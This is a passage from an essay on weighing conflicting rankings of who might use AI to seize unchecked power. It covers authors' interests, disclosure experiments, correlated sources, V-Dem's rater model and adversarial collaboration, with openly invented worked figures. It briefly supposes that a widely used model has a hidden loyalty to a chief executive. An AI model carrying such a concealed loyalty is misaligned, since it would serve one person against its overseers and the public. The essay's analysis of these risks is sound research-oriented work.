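| Names this actor first if the claim is true | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Names this actor first if the claim is false | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 6 |
| Reader's probability beforehand | 30% | 30% |
| After the author names this actor first | 34% | 72% |
| After the author names another actor first | 10% | 24% |

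The last row gives the reader's estimate if each author names somebody else. It is surprising when a defense-linked author doesn't name China, so the reader's estimate should fall from 30 percent to 10 percent. Most employees wouldn't name AI companies, so when one doesn't, the estimate should fall only to 24 percent.

If one answer raises a reader's estimate, the other has to lower it. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes this point about car advertisements. Anyone who expects an advertisement to make them like the car more is biased, because they could adjust their opinion before watching it. In both invented cases, the resulting estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 30 percent.

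The arithmetic is much more reliable than the figures that go into it. Nobody has published how often defense analysts name China when it isn't the largest risk, so 0.80 is a guess. In the employee's case, the answer depends heavily on the 0.05. If 15 percent of employees would name AI companies even when the claim was false, the ratio would be 2, and the reader should end up at 46 percent instead of 72. Trying several values and reporting the range is more honest than reporting a single result.

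The reader also has to decide which employees count as similar. Someone who has just resigned, or who works for one AI company and mainly accuses its competitors, has less to lose than a loyal employee who criticizes the whole industry. The ratio of 6 would be too high for the first two.

It usually makes little difference here whether the job produced the opinion or the opinion led to the job. Either way, defense bodies will have many analysts who name China whether or not it is the largest risk. But if a reader knows that one of these analysts reached the same conclusion years earlier, while working for nobody with a stake in it, the earlier statement deserves a higher ratio.

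### Amodei's list in two parts

Amodei makes at least two claims about AI companies: that they are dangerous enough to include in his list and that they belong last. His position as head of one such company affects the two claims differently.

Including them is a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm its author or the author's employer if people believed it. He also writes that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for governing AI companies, and that the public should watch these companies' connection to government. Readers who believe him have a reason to support tighter control of Anthropic.

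Suppose the chief executive of such a company would put AI companies on the list with probability 0.60 if they are a serious danger, and 0.20 if they aren't. The ratio is 3, which would raise a reader's probability that they are a serious danger from 30 percent to 56 percent. These figures are invented too, but a ratio below the employee's 6 seems right, because Anthropic is known for warning about AI and leaving its own industry off the list might have looked odd.

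Amodei loses nothing by placing the companies last. He might do it with probability 0.90 if they really are the least dangerous of the four groups, and 0.70 if they aren't. That ratio, about 1.3, would raise a reader's probability that they are the least dangerous from 30 percent to 36. So the list is fairly good evidence that AI companies are dangerous, but very weak evidence that they are less dangerous than governments. His reasons for the order still need an answer, but his choice of it adds little to them.

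Amodei ranked AI companies last, but still above every actor he left out, including chip makers, so he could have treated them slightly more leniently. However, he placed all three kinds of government above AI companies, and his interest is still a reason to discount that comparison.

### Small admissions that win trust

When an author includes his own industry in a ranking, readers may be tempted to take this as a sign of honesty and trust where he placed it. According to Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), people expect others to argue for their own interests, and when someone argues against their own interests, people consider that person more trustworthy and the message more valid.

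Trusting authors more when they argue against their apparent interest is reasonable as long as they don't exploit that trust. EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors* describes Adam Berinsky's tests of ways to correct a false rumor about US health care reform. Non-partisan corrections did not work, and a correction from a Democratic source lowered support for the reform. A correction from a partisan who seemed to benefit from the rumor worked best, though only in the short run. Anyone who reads such research can learn to be more persuasive by finding a surprising speaker or sounding like one.

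*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation, cites research in which company managers also seemed more credible, at least for a while, after disclosing bad news about future earnings. An executive who understands this can admit something minor in order to be believed about something more important.

Such admissions lose most of their value as evidence once companies use them as a tactic. Suppose a communications adviser persuades companies that a little self-criticism wins trust, and 25 percent of employees now name AI companies as the largest risk even when the claim is false. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.2, and the reader should move only from 30 percent to 34 percent, no further than for the defense-linked author who names China.

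*Good Lies* (2019) models a client who consults an expert more than once. The client doesn't initially know how good the expert's information is or whether the expert favors one course of action. After the first round, the client compares the advice with what turned out to be true and revises his view of both. Readers of AI rankings can seldom make that comparison, because nobody yet knows who will seize power. They may trust an author more after an admission that has never been tested.

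Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) repeated Amodei's admission as one of his essay's main warnings. There is no evidence that he included it as a tactic, and the dispute with the Pentagon suggests that he means at least some of his warnings. Readers can still ask how much an admission would hurt its author if everyone believed it. A general statement that companies deserve scrutiny would hurt him little, because most executives could sign it.

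Amodei goes somewhat further by suggesting public promises AI companies could make. One is not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, which would be an easy promise for a company with no such plans. Another is not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. This second promise would restrict a chief executive. A company that made it binding and let outsiders check compliance would give much stronger evidence than one that only admitted to a risk.

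### When disclosure makes advice worse

Amodei discloses an interest when he remarks that his warning is awkward for the head of an AI company. In a well-known experiment, disclosing an interest made both the advice and the decisions of the people who received it worse. Readers often treat disclosure as a safeguard because they can discount an interest only if they know about it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reported that people don't discount biased advice enough, and that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers more biased. According to Cain's dissertation, the team recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to guess the value of six jars of coins, each worth $10 to $30. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggestion. Estimators read the suggestion, then saw the jar from three feet away for about ten seconds, and earned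 more for accurate guesses.

Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the team told only some of the estimators about this conflict. The table shows the averages in dollars.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
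| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested values about $3 above what they privately believed, and about $7 above when they had to disclose the conflict. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more after disclosure, which did not offset the extra $4. They therefore made larger errors when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden. They also earned less, though that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

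Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel that exaggerating is fair once they have warned the listener. The second explanation is more worrying for published essays, because an author who has sincerely disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less need to guard against it.

The coin jars were an awkward test because students tended to undervalue them even when they had no reason to mislead anyone, so inflated advice sometimes happened to be closer to the truth. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices from detailed information and kept the same partner for four rounds. On average, advisers who shared their partner's interests suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $236,000, and those who had to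 write out a disclosure by hand suggested about $255,000.

Later researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that other experiments found benefits, but argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

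Unlike these advisers, writers on AI rarely earn a known sum for each exaggeration, and their readers can compare them with critics. The experiments therefore can't show that Amodei or anyone else overstated a threat after disclosing an interest, but they do show that a disclosure is no reason to trust an author's judgment more. Hiding the interest would be no better, because readers would then have no basis for a discount.

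Even readers who decide to discount a ranking may not manage it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after first suggesting an answer that was either 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. They told some students that the person who supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect. A published ranking of threats may influence readers in the same way, so it is safer for them to write down their own ranking before looking at someone else's.

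### Seeing bias mainly in other people

Readers' own interests and loyalties can also influence which authors they discount. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. In their surveys, respondents considered themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travelers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves above average insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective even after reading how the bias could have affected them.

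Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons why people see more bias in others than in themselves, besides the wish to think well of themselves. People look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, although bias mostly works without their noticing. They also believe they see the world as it is, so they assume that anyone who sees it differently is biased.

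This could explain part of the disagreement between the camps. A defense analyst thinks an academic critic ignores China out of ideology, and the critic thinks the analyst fears China out of financial interest. Each may be partly right about the other. But disagreement alone is poor evidence of bias, since they would disagree just as sharply if only one were biased, or if they were answering different questions.

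A reader can avoid going easier on authors they favor by estimating the same two probabilities for every author, which are the chance of naming an actor when it is the largest risk and the chance of naming it when it isn't. Someone who guesses that a defense-linked author would name China with probability 0.80 when China isn't the largest risk should also guess how often an institute founded to criticize technology companies would name those companies when they aren't. If that probability is also 0.80, and both authors are equally likely to name the right actor when the claim is true, their statements deserve the same likelihood ratio.

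### When the interested author knows most

One objection to discounting interested authors is that those with the largest stake often know the most, because AI companies and intelligence agencies hold evidence that outsiders never see. A reader who trusted only authors without a stake might be left with people who have no working experience of the subject.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate a source's expertise from its bias, which makes this objection easier to weigh. Expertise is how closely people expect a source's reports to follow the truth, and bias is how far they expect those reports to lean in one direction. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is biased, but it is more useful than one that is right on average but often off by ten degrees, because anyone who knows about the bias can subtract it.

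The comparison supports the objection only if readers know the size of the bias. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers knew more than estimators, but estimators could not tell whether a particular adviser had added one dollar or ten. Readers can likewise guess the direction of an author's bias from the author's employer, but not its size. Bias can also weaken the link between what an author knows and what the author writes. If an insider would name China whatever the secret reports contained, readers learn nothing about the reports from that answer.

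*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader's choice between an adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If it grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser. An adviser's knowledge can therefore justify accepting a limited amount of bias.

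Readers of rankings can rely on different authors for different things. Company insiders are the best source on how few people could control a model, what the company logs and who could change those logs. Their answers are useful even to readers who ignore their opinion on whether a chief executive is more dangerous than a president. An insider who supplies facts that outsiders can later confirm also gives them a reason to believe that insider's later factual claims.

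## How to combine rankings from authors with different interests

Readers who have discounted each author separately still have several rankings that disagree. Averaging them looks fair, but the result depends on how many authors each camp has, whose scores the reader discounts, and by how much. A careful reader can work in this order:

1. Choose one question and treat every ranking as an answer to it.
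2. Record each author's employer, funders and nationality.
3. Group authors whose errors are likely to be related.
4. Adjust for the direction in which each group probably leans.
5. Repeat the calculation with other groupings and adjustments, and see whether the order changes.

### Preparing the rankings

Published rankings are based on different questions, so the reader needs a common question to combine them, such as how likely each actor is to use AI by 2035 to gain power that courts, elections and rivals can no longer check.

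An author may miss this target because of bias or because they were answering a different question. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) separate these two problems when combining medical studies. They write down the target question, then describe an ideal version of each study. They call differences between the real study and its ideal version internal bias, and differences between the ideal version and the target question external bias.

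Forethought's report ranks likely coup plotters, so it has no entry for a party that already governs. Ideally, somebody with no link to an AI company would write such a ranking, but it would have the same gap, so the authors' funding doesn't explain it. When rankings are combined, the Chinese Communist Party's score from this report should stay blank instead of counting as zero.

It is best to record authors' interests before looking at their scores. Turner and colleagues warn assessors not to judge a study's bias by the size of its result. Someone who decides that an analyst is biased because the analyst gave China a 9, and then lowers the 9 to correct for that bias, is reasoning circularly.

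The record should also include shared evidence, co-authors and advisers. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes experts whose opinions depend on one another because they have seen the same information. If ten analysts all rely on one study of Chinese military contracts, their opinions together provide little more evidence than the study itself.

### How much a camp's agreement is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, the equivalent number is

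n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

An r of 0 means the authors' errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they all make the same error. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters. Averaging ten reports with unrelated errors cuts the variance to a tenth of a single report's. If r is 0.6, the variance only falls to (1 + 9 × 0.6) ÷ 10, or 0.64, of a single report's, which is what you would get from averaging about 1.6 independent reports.

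| Correlation r | Ten reports count as | Any number of reports counts as at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If errors in reports from the same camp have a correlation (r) of 0.6, an eleventh report from that camp adds less than 0.01 to the effective number of independent reports, while a report from an equally reliable author with unrelated errors adds 1. Clemen and Winkler found that when sources are dependent, the value of each additional one can fall very rapidly.

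Counting ten related authors as ten independent ones can cause a large error. Suppose a reader who gives China a 30 percent chance of being the largest risk hears ten defense-linked authors name it, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. Multiplying the ten ratios raises the reader's estimate to about 70 percent. Counting the authors as 1.6 independent ones, which is only a rough correction, raises it to 36 percent.

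The relevant correlation is between authors' errors rather than their opinions, since ten analysts may all name China because it really is the largest risk. Measuring that correlation would require many judgments by the same authors on cases with known answers. Nobody appears to have done this for writers on AI and power, so 0.6 is a guess and other values are worth trying.

### An example with twelve authors

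In this invented example, twelve authors score three actors from 0 to 10 on the same question, and authors in the same camp give the same scores.

| Camp | Authors | Chinese state | US executive | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-linked | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Company-linked | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Academic critics | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Non-US | 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The next table combines these scores in six ways. The last three rows give equal weight to whichever camps remain.

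| Rule | Chinese state | US executive | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the twelve authors | 7.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Weight each camp by the dependence formula, with r = 0.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Weight the four camps equally | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Merge the defense-linked and company-linked camps | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Drop defense-linked scores for both states and company-linked scores for companies | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
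| Also drop the critics' scores for companies and the non-US author's for the US executive | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Averaging all the authors' rankings treats the authors as independent (r = 0), and weighting the camps equally treats each camp as a single author (r = 1). China ranks first at every value of r from 0 to 1, so a reader who accepts the four camps doesn't need to know r to decide who comes first.

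How authors are grouped matters more. Anthropic and Scale AI both sell to the US government's security agencies, so a reader could reasonably put company-linked and defense-linked authors in one group. That change alone moves China from first to last and puts AI companies first.

Dropping scores from authors who have an interest in the result also changes the order. A reader might drop the defense-linked scores for both states because those authors have military clients, and the company-linked scores for companies because those authors may exempt their own firms. The US executive and AI companies then tie for first place. But critics of big technology firms also have a mission, and a foreign author may have national loyalties. If the reader drops those scores as well, the US executive leads alone.

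Each of the three actors comes first under at least one of these rules, even though the scores stay the same. Anyone who chooses a rule after seeing the scores can therefore choose which actor comes first.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the bias

A simple rater model describes where each score comes from:

score = true level + camp bias + noise

Noise consists of individual authors' errors, which tend to cancel out as more authors are added. Camp bias is the error that a whole camp shares about a particular actor, so adding more authors from that camp doesn't remove it.

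A reader who trusts the defense-linked authors completely would take the true levels to be 9, 4 and 3, and would conclude that the academic critics are wrong by −5, +3 and +6. A reader who trusts the critics would take the true levels to be 4, 7 and 9, and would conclude that the defense-linked authors are wrong by +5, −3 and −6. With suitable biases for the other two camps, both explanations reproduce every score exactly.

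The model has 15 unknowns (three true levels and twelve camp biases) but only twelve camp averages to estimate them from. Recruiting a hundred more defense analysts would make that camp's averages more precise but wouldn't add any new ones. Raising an actor's true level by two points and lowering every camp's bias toward that actor by two leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

Solving the model requires an anchor, which is outside information or an assumption that fixes a true level or a bias. The simple averages all rely on such an assumption. Weighting the four camps equally gives the true levels only if their biases cancel out for each actor. Dropping scores works only if the biases in the remaining scores cancel out, and that assumption is no easier to defend.

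### V-Dem's shared test cases

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has a similar problem when it rates countries from expert judgments. About five experts independently rate each country for each year on questions such as how free its people are from political killings. They answer on a scale from 0 to 4, but may disagree about where "somewhat respected" ends and "mostly respected" begins. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's solution.

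V-Dem's model assumes that each expert perceives the true level with some error, then applies personal cutoffs to turn that perception into a category. Two experts might both place a country at 2.4 on the underlying scale but give different answers because one requires 2.2 for "mostly respected" and the other requires 2.6. The model estimates each expert's cutoffs and reliability, and gives more reliable experts more weight.

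Estimating cutoffs is fairly easy for experts on the same country, because they have typically rated the same century or so of its history. But most experts rate only one country, so it is much harder to tell whether Swedish experts are more generous than Cambodian ones. When Pemstein and colleagues tried a standard version of the model, it sometimes pulled northern European countries with perfect scores toward the middle of the scale, because the data contained too little to connect those countries to the rest.

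V-Dem connects them in three ways:

- **Anchoring vignettes** are short descriptions of imaginary countries, without names or dates, which any expert can rate.
- **Bridge coders** rate a second country over a long period.
- **Lateral coders** rate several other countries, usually for a single year.

If an expert rates the vignettes higher than other experts do, the model estimates lower cutoffs for that expert and corrects for them in the expert's ratings of real countries.

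A survey of authors who write about AI could do the same. Its organizers would write several fictional cases, such as a security agency that controls its country's only advanced AI model and can ignore the courts. Authors from every group would rate these cases and then the real actors. China specialists would also rate American companies, and company staff would rate the Chinese state.

Vignettes about unnamed actors would correct only part of the disagreement. Suppose they show that defense-linked authors score everything one point too high and academic critics score everything one point too low. Correcting for this changes the two groups' scores for China from 9 and 4 to 8 and 5, which narrows the gap, but it changes their scores for the US executive from 4 and 7 to 3 and 8, which widens it. The groups still rank the two actors in opposite orders, because a uniform correction shifts all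 of a group's scores by the same amount.

The camps accuse one another of judging some actors by a harsher standard than others. V-Dem's model doesn't handle this well. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that it largely assumes away systematic biases other than differences in cutoffs, and they are still looking for ways to deal with raters who use different cutoffs for different countries.

Organizers of an AI survey could look for a double standard by telling a random half of the authors that a fictional agency is Chinese and the other half that it is American. If defense-linked authors rated the Chinese version two points higher, the agency's stated nationality would be affecting their scores. The difference might reflect prejudice or real knowledge of how Chinese agencies behave, so the description should state as many relevant facts as possible.

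Asking authors to rate unfamiliar actors can also produce unreliable ratings. Few V-Dem experts can rate more than a few countries, and those who rate a country outside their specialty sometimes see it very differently from its specialists. V-Dem therefore uses these outside ratings to learn how experts use the scale, but leaves them out when it estimates the countries' scores. An AI survey could similarly use a China specialist's rating of Anthropic to learn how that specialist uses the scale, and leave it out of Anthropic's score.

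Someone also has to decide how dangerous each fictional case should be. V-Dem's designers write each vignette to fall near a chosen level, which experts' ratings can then change. They replace vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and in 2018 they replaced about a fifth of the vignettes for this reason. For AI, authors from every side should approve the vignettes before anyone rates them, or those who dislike the resulting ranking will blame the wording.

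V-Dem is also investigating a simpler task where experts only say which of two cases ranks higher. This would suit rankings of power concentrators, many of which give an order without scores. In the twelve-author example, two camps place China above AI companies and two place it below, so counting camps gives a tie. China's half-point lead under equal weighting comes entirely from the size of the scores, which depends on how each camp uses the scale.

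That lead is too small to mean much. V-Dem is confident that two scores differ when their confidence intervals don't overlap. A rough interval for each equally weighted average is one standard error either side, calculated from the spread of the four camps' scores. This gives 5.3 to 7.7 for China, 5.1 to 6.9 for the US executive and 4.5 to 7.5 for AI companies. All three intervals overlap, so by V-Dem's rule the three can't be ranked with confidence.

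### Adjusting scores instead of dropping them

Medical reviewers often exclude studies they consider too weak or not relevant enough. Turner and colleagues tried to keep such studies and adjust their results. Their example was an injection that prevents pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from developing an immune reaction that can harm later babies. The British body that evaluates treatments had relied mainly on the two studies it considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues used eight, most of them not randomized.

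For each likely bias in each study, the paper's four authors independently marked a range for how far it could have shifted the result. They chose ranges that they thought were twice as likely to contain the true figure as to miss it. Adjusting for all the biases moved the combined odds ratio from 0.28 to 0.25 (below 1 means the injection helps) and almost tripled its variance, so the injection still looked effective, but with much less certainty. Using each author's judgments separately gave odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31.

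The authors concede that these ranges are subjective, but argue that excluding studies requires an even stronger judgment, because it treats the excluded evidence as worthless and the rest as perfect. Dropping the defense-linked scores for China while accepting the academic critics' scores as they are requires the same judgment.

A reader of the twelve-author example could instead assume that defense-linked authors score China d points too high and the US executive d points too low, and that company-linked authors score AI companies d points too low. With the camps weighted equally, the corrected averages are:

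- China: 6.5 − d/4
- US executive and AI companies: 6.0 + d/4

The three are equal when d is 1, so China stays first only if these authors are off by less than one point out of ten. If the reader averages authors instead of camps, China stays first until d reaches 2.5. If the reader weights camps equally but suspects all of them, and so also takes d points off the critics' score for companies and the non-US author's score for the US executive, China stays first until d reaches 2.

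Reporting the tipping point is more useful than choosing one value of d, because readers can compare it with their own opinion of the authors. Someone who thinks d could be anything from 0 to 4 should conclude that China may be anywhere from half a point ahead to 1.5 points behind.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives a reason to report ranges like this. It argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, not randomness. In its example, one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and no single figure conveys that. For the twelve authors, the six rules give ranges of 5.7 to 7.6 for China, 5.1 to 6.7 for the US executive, and 4.7 to 6.8 for AI companies.

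In medicine, researchers can measure how much certain flaws have distorted past trials. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, set out to combine such measurements with experts' assessments of each trial. For rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power, there is no collection of past cases to measure, so readers must choose d by judgment alone.

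### Adversarial collaboration

Authors who disagree can also design a study together, called an adversarial collaboration. They agree in advance on what each side predicts and what would count against it. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right*, tested rival claims about whether political conservatives, people at both extremes or neither group are slower to update their beliefs on evidence. They ran two studies with 6,181 participants in total and concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "The Answer Depends on the Question".

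Adversarial collaborations seldom produce a clear winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. These scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came to understand the problem in a more nuanced way. Most said the work was harder than an ordinary project but produced better research. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these opinions are probably too favorable.

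The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in April and May 2023, with 22 participants who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe. The concerned group estimated 20 percent and the skeptics about 0.12 percent. Much of the project was a search for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The institute gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent and would still do so after a deadly cyberattack, so a question about cyberattacks has no value as a crux for that person.

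Authors who rank power concentrators could use cruxes in the same way. A defense analyst and an academic critic might each say how their scores would change if auditors found that a widely used model had a hidden loyalty to a chief executive, or if China started letting outsiders inspect its largest AI projects. If neither would change their scores, they probably disagree about values or the distant future, and gathering more facts of that kind won't help.

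Bowes and colleagues could test their rival predictions on thousands of people in a study. Nobody can run an experiment to see who seizes power, so a collaboration on rankings could only test smaller claims, such as how few employees could secretly alter a model. It would also need willing opponents, but an author in Shanghai can't safely agree in advance on what evidence would justify ranking the Communist Party first, and a company may not let its staff make such an agreement about its chief executive.

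### When every camp shares a bias

All these methods rely on disagreement between camps to expose bias, so they can't correct a mistake that every camp makes. Suppose all twelve authors score China two points too high, perhaps because they read the same newspapers. Comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the error, but correcting it would lower China's average by two points under every rule in the table. With the camps weighted equally, its average would fall from 6.5 to 4.5, moving China from first to last.

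V-Dem's method could make a shared bias harder to notice. It estimates each expert's reliability from the ratings themselves, without comparing them to known correct answers. If four of five experts share an error, the method may estimate that the one who is right is unreliable and give that expert's ratings less weight. Vignettes don't solve this, because they mainly show how experts differ from one another.

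In medicine, Turner and colleagues adjust for biases within each study but not for the likelihood that different studies are biased in the same direction. They expect such shared bias, and say the results therefore deserve even less weight than their adjustment gives them. Adversarial collaboration has a similar limitation, since collaborators test the claims they disagree about and have little reason to examine an assumption they share.

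Authors with different interests may still leave out the same actors. If none of them scores a Gulf monarchy that is buying advanced AI, for example, averaging their scores won't add it to the combined ranking. Before combining the rankings, a reader can list the actors with enough computing power, money or military force to matter and check whether any are missing from every ranking.

Detecting an error that all the authors share requires evidence other than their opinions of present-day actors. Organizers could give the authors anonymous records of past rulers, generals and company heads, each ending before the outcome was clear, and ask which of these people went on to escape the checks on their power. If every group of authors overrated foreign governments and underrated domestic ones, organizers could detect this by comparing the answers with what happened. But no one in those records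 had AI that could replace soldiers and officials, so the test could miss an error that every group makes only about AI.
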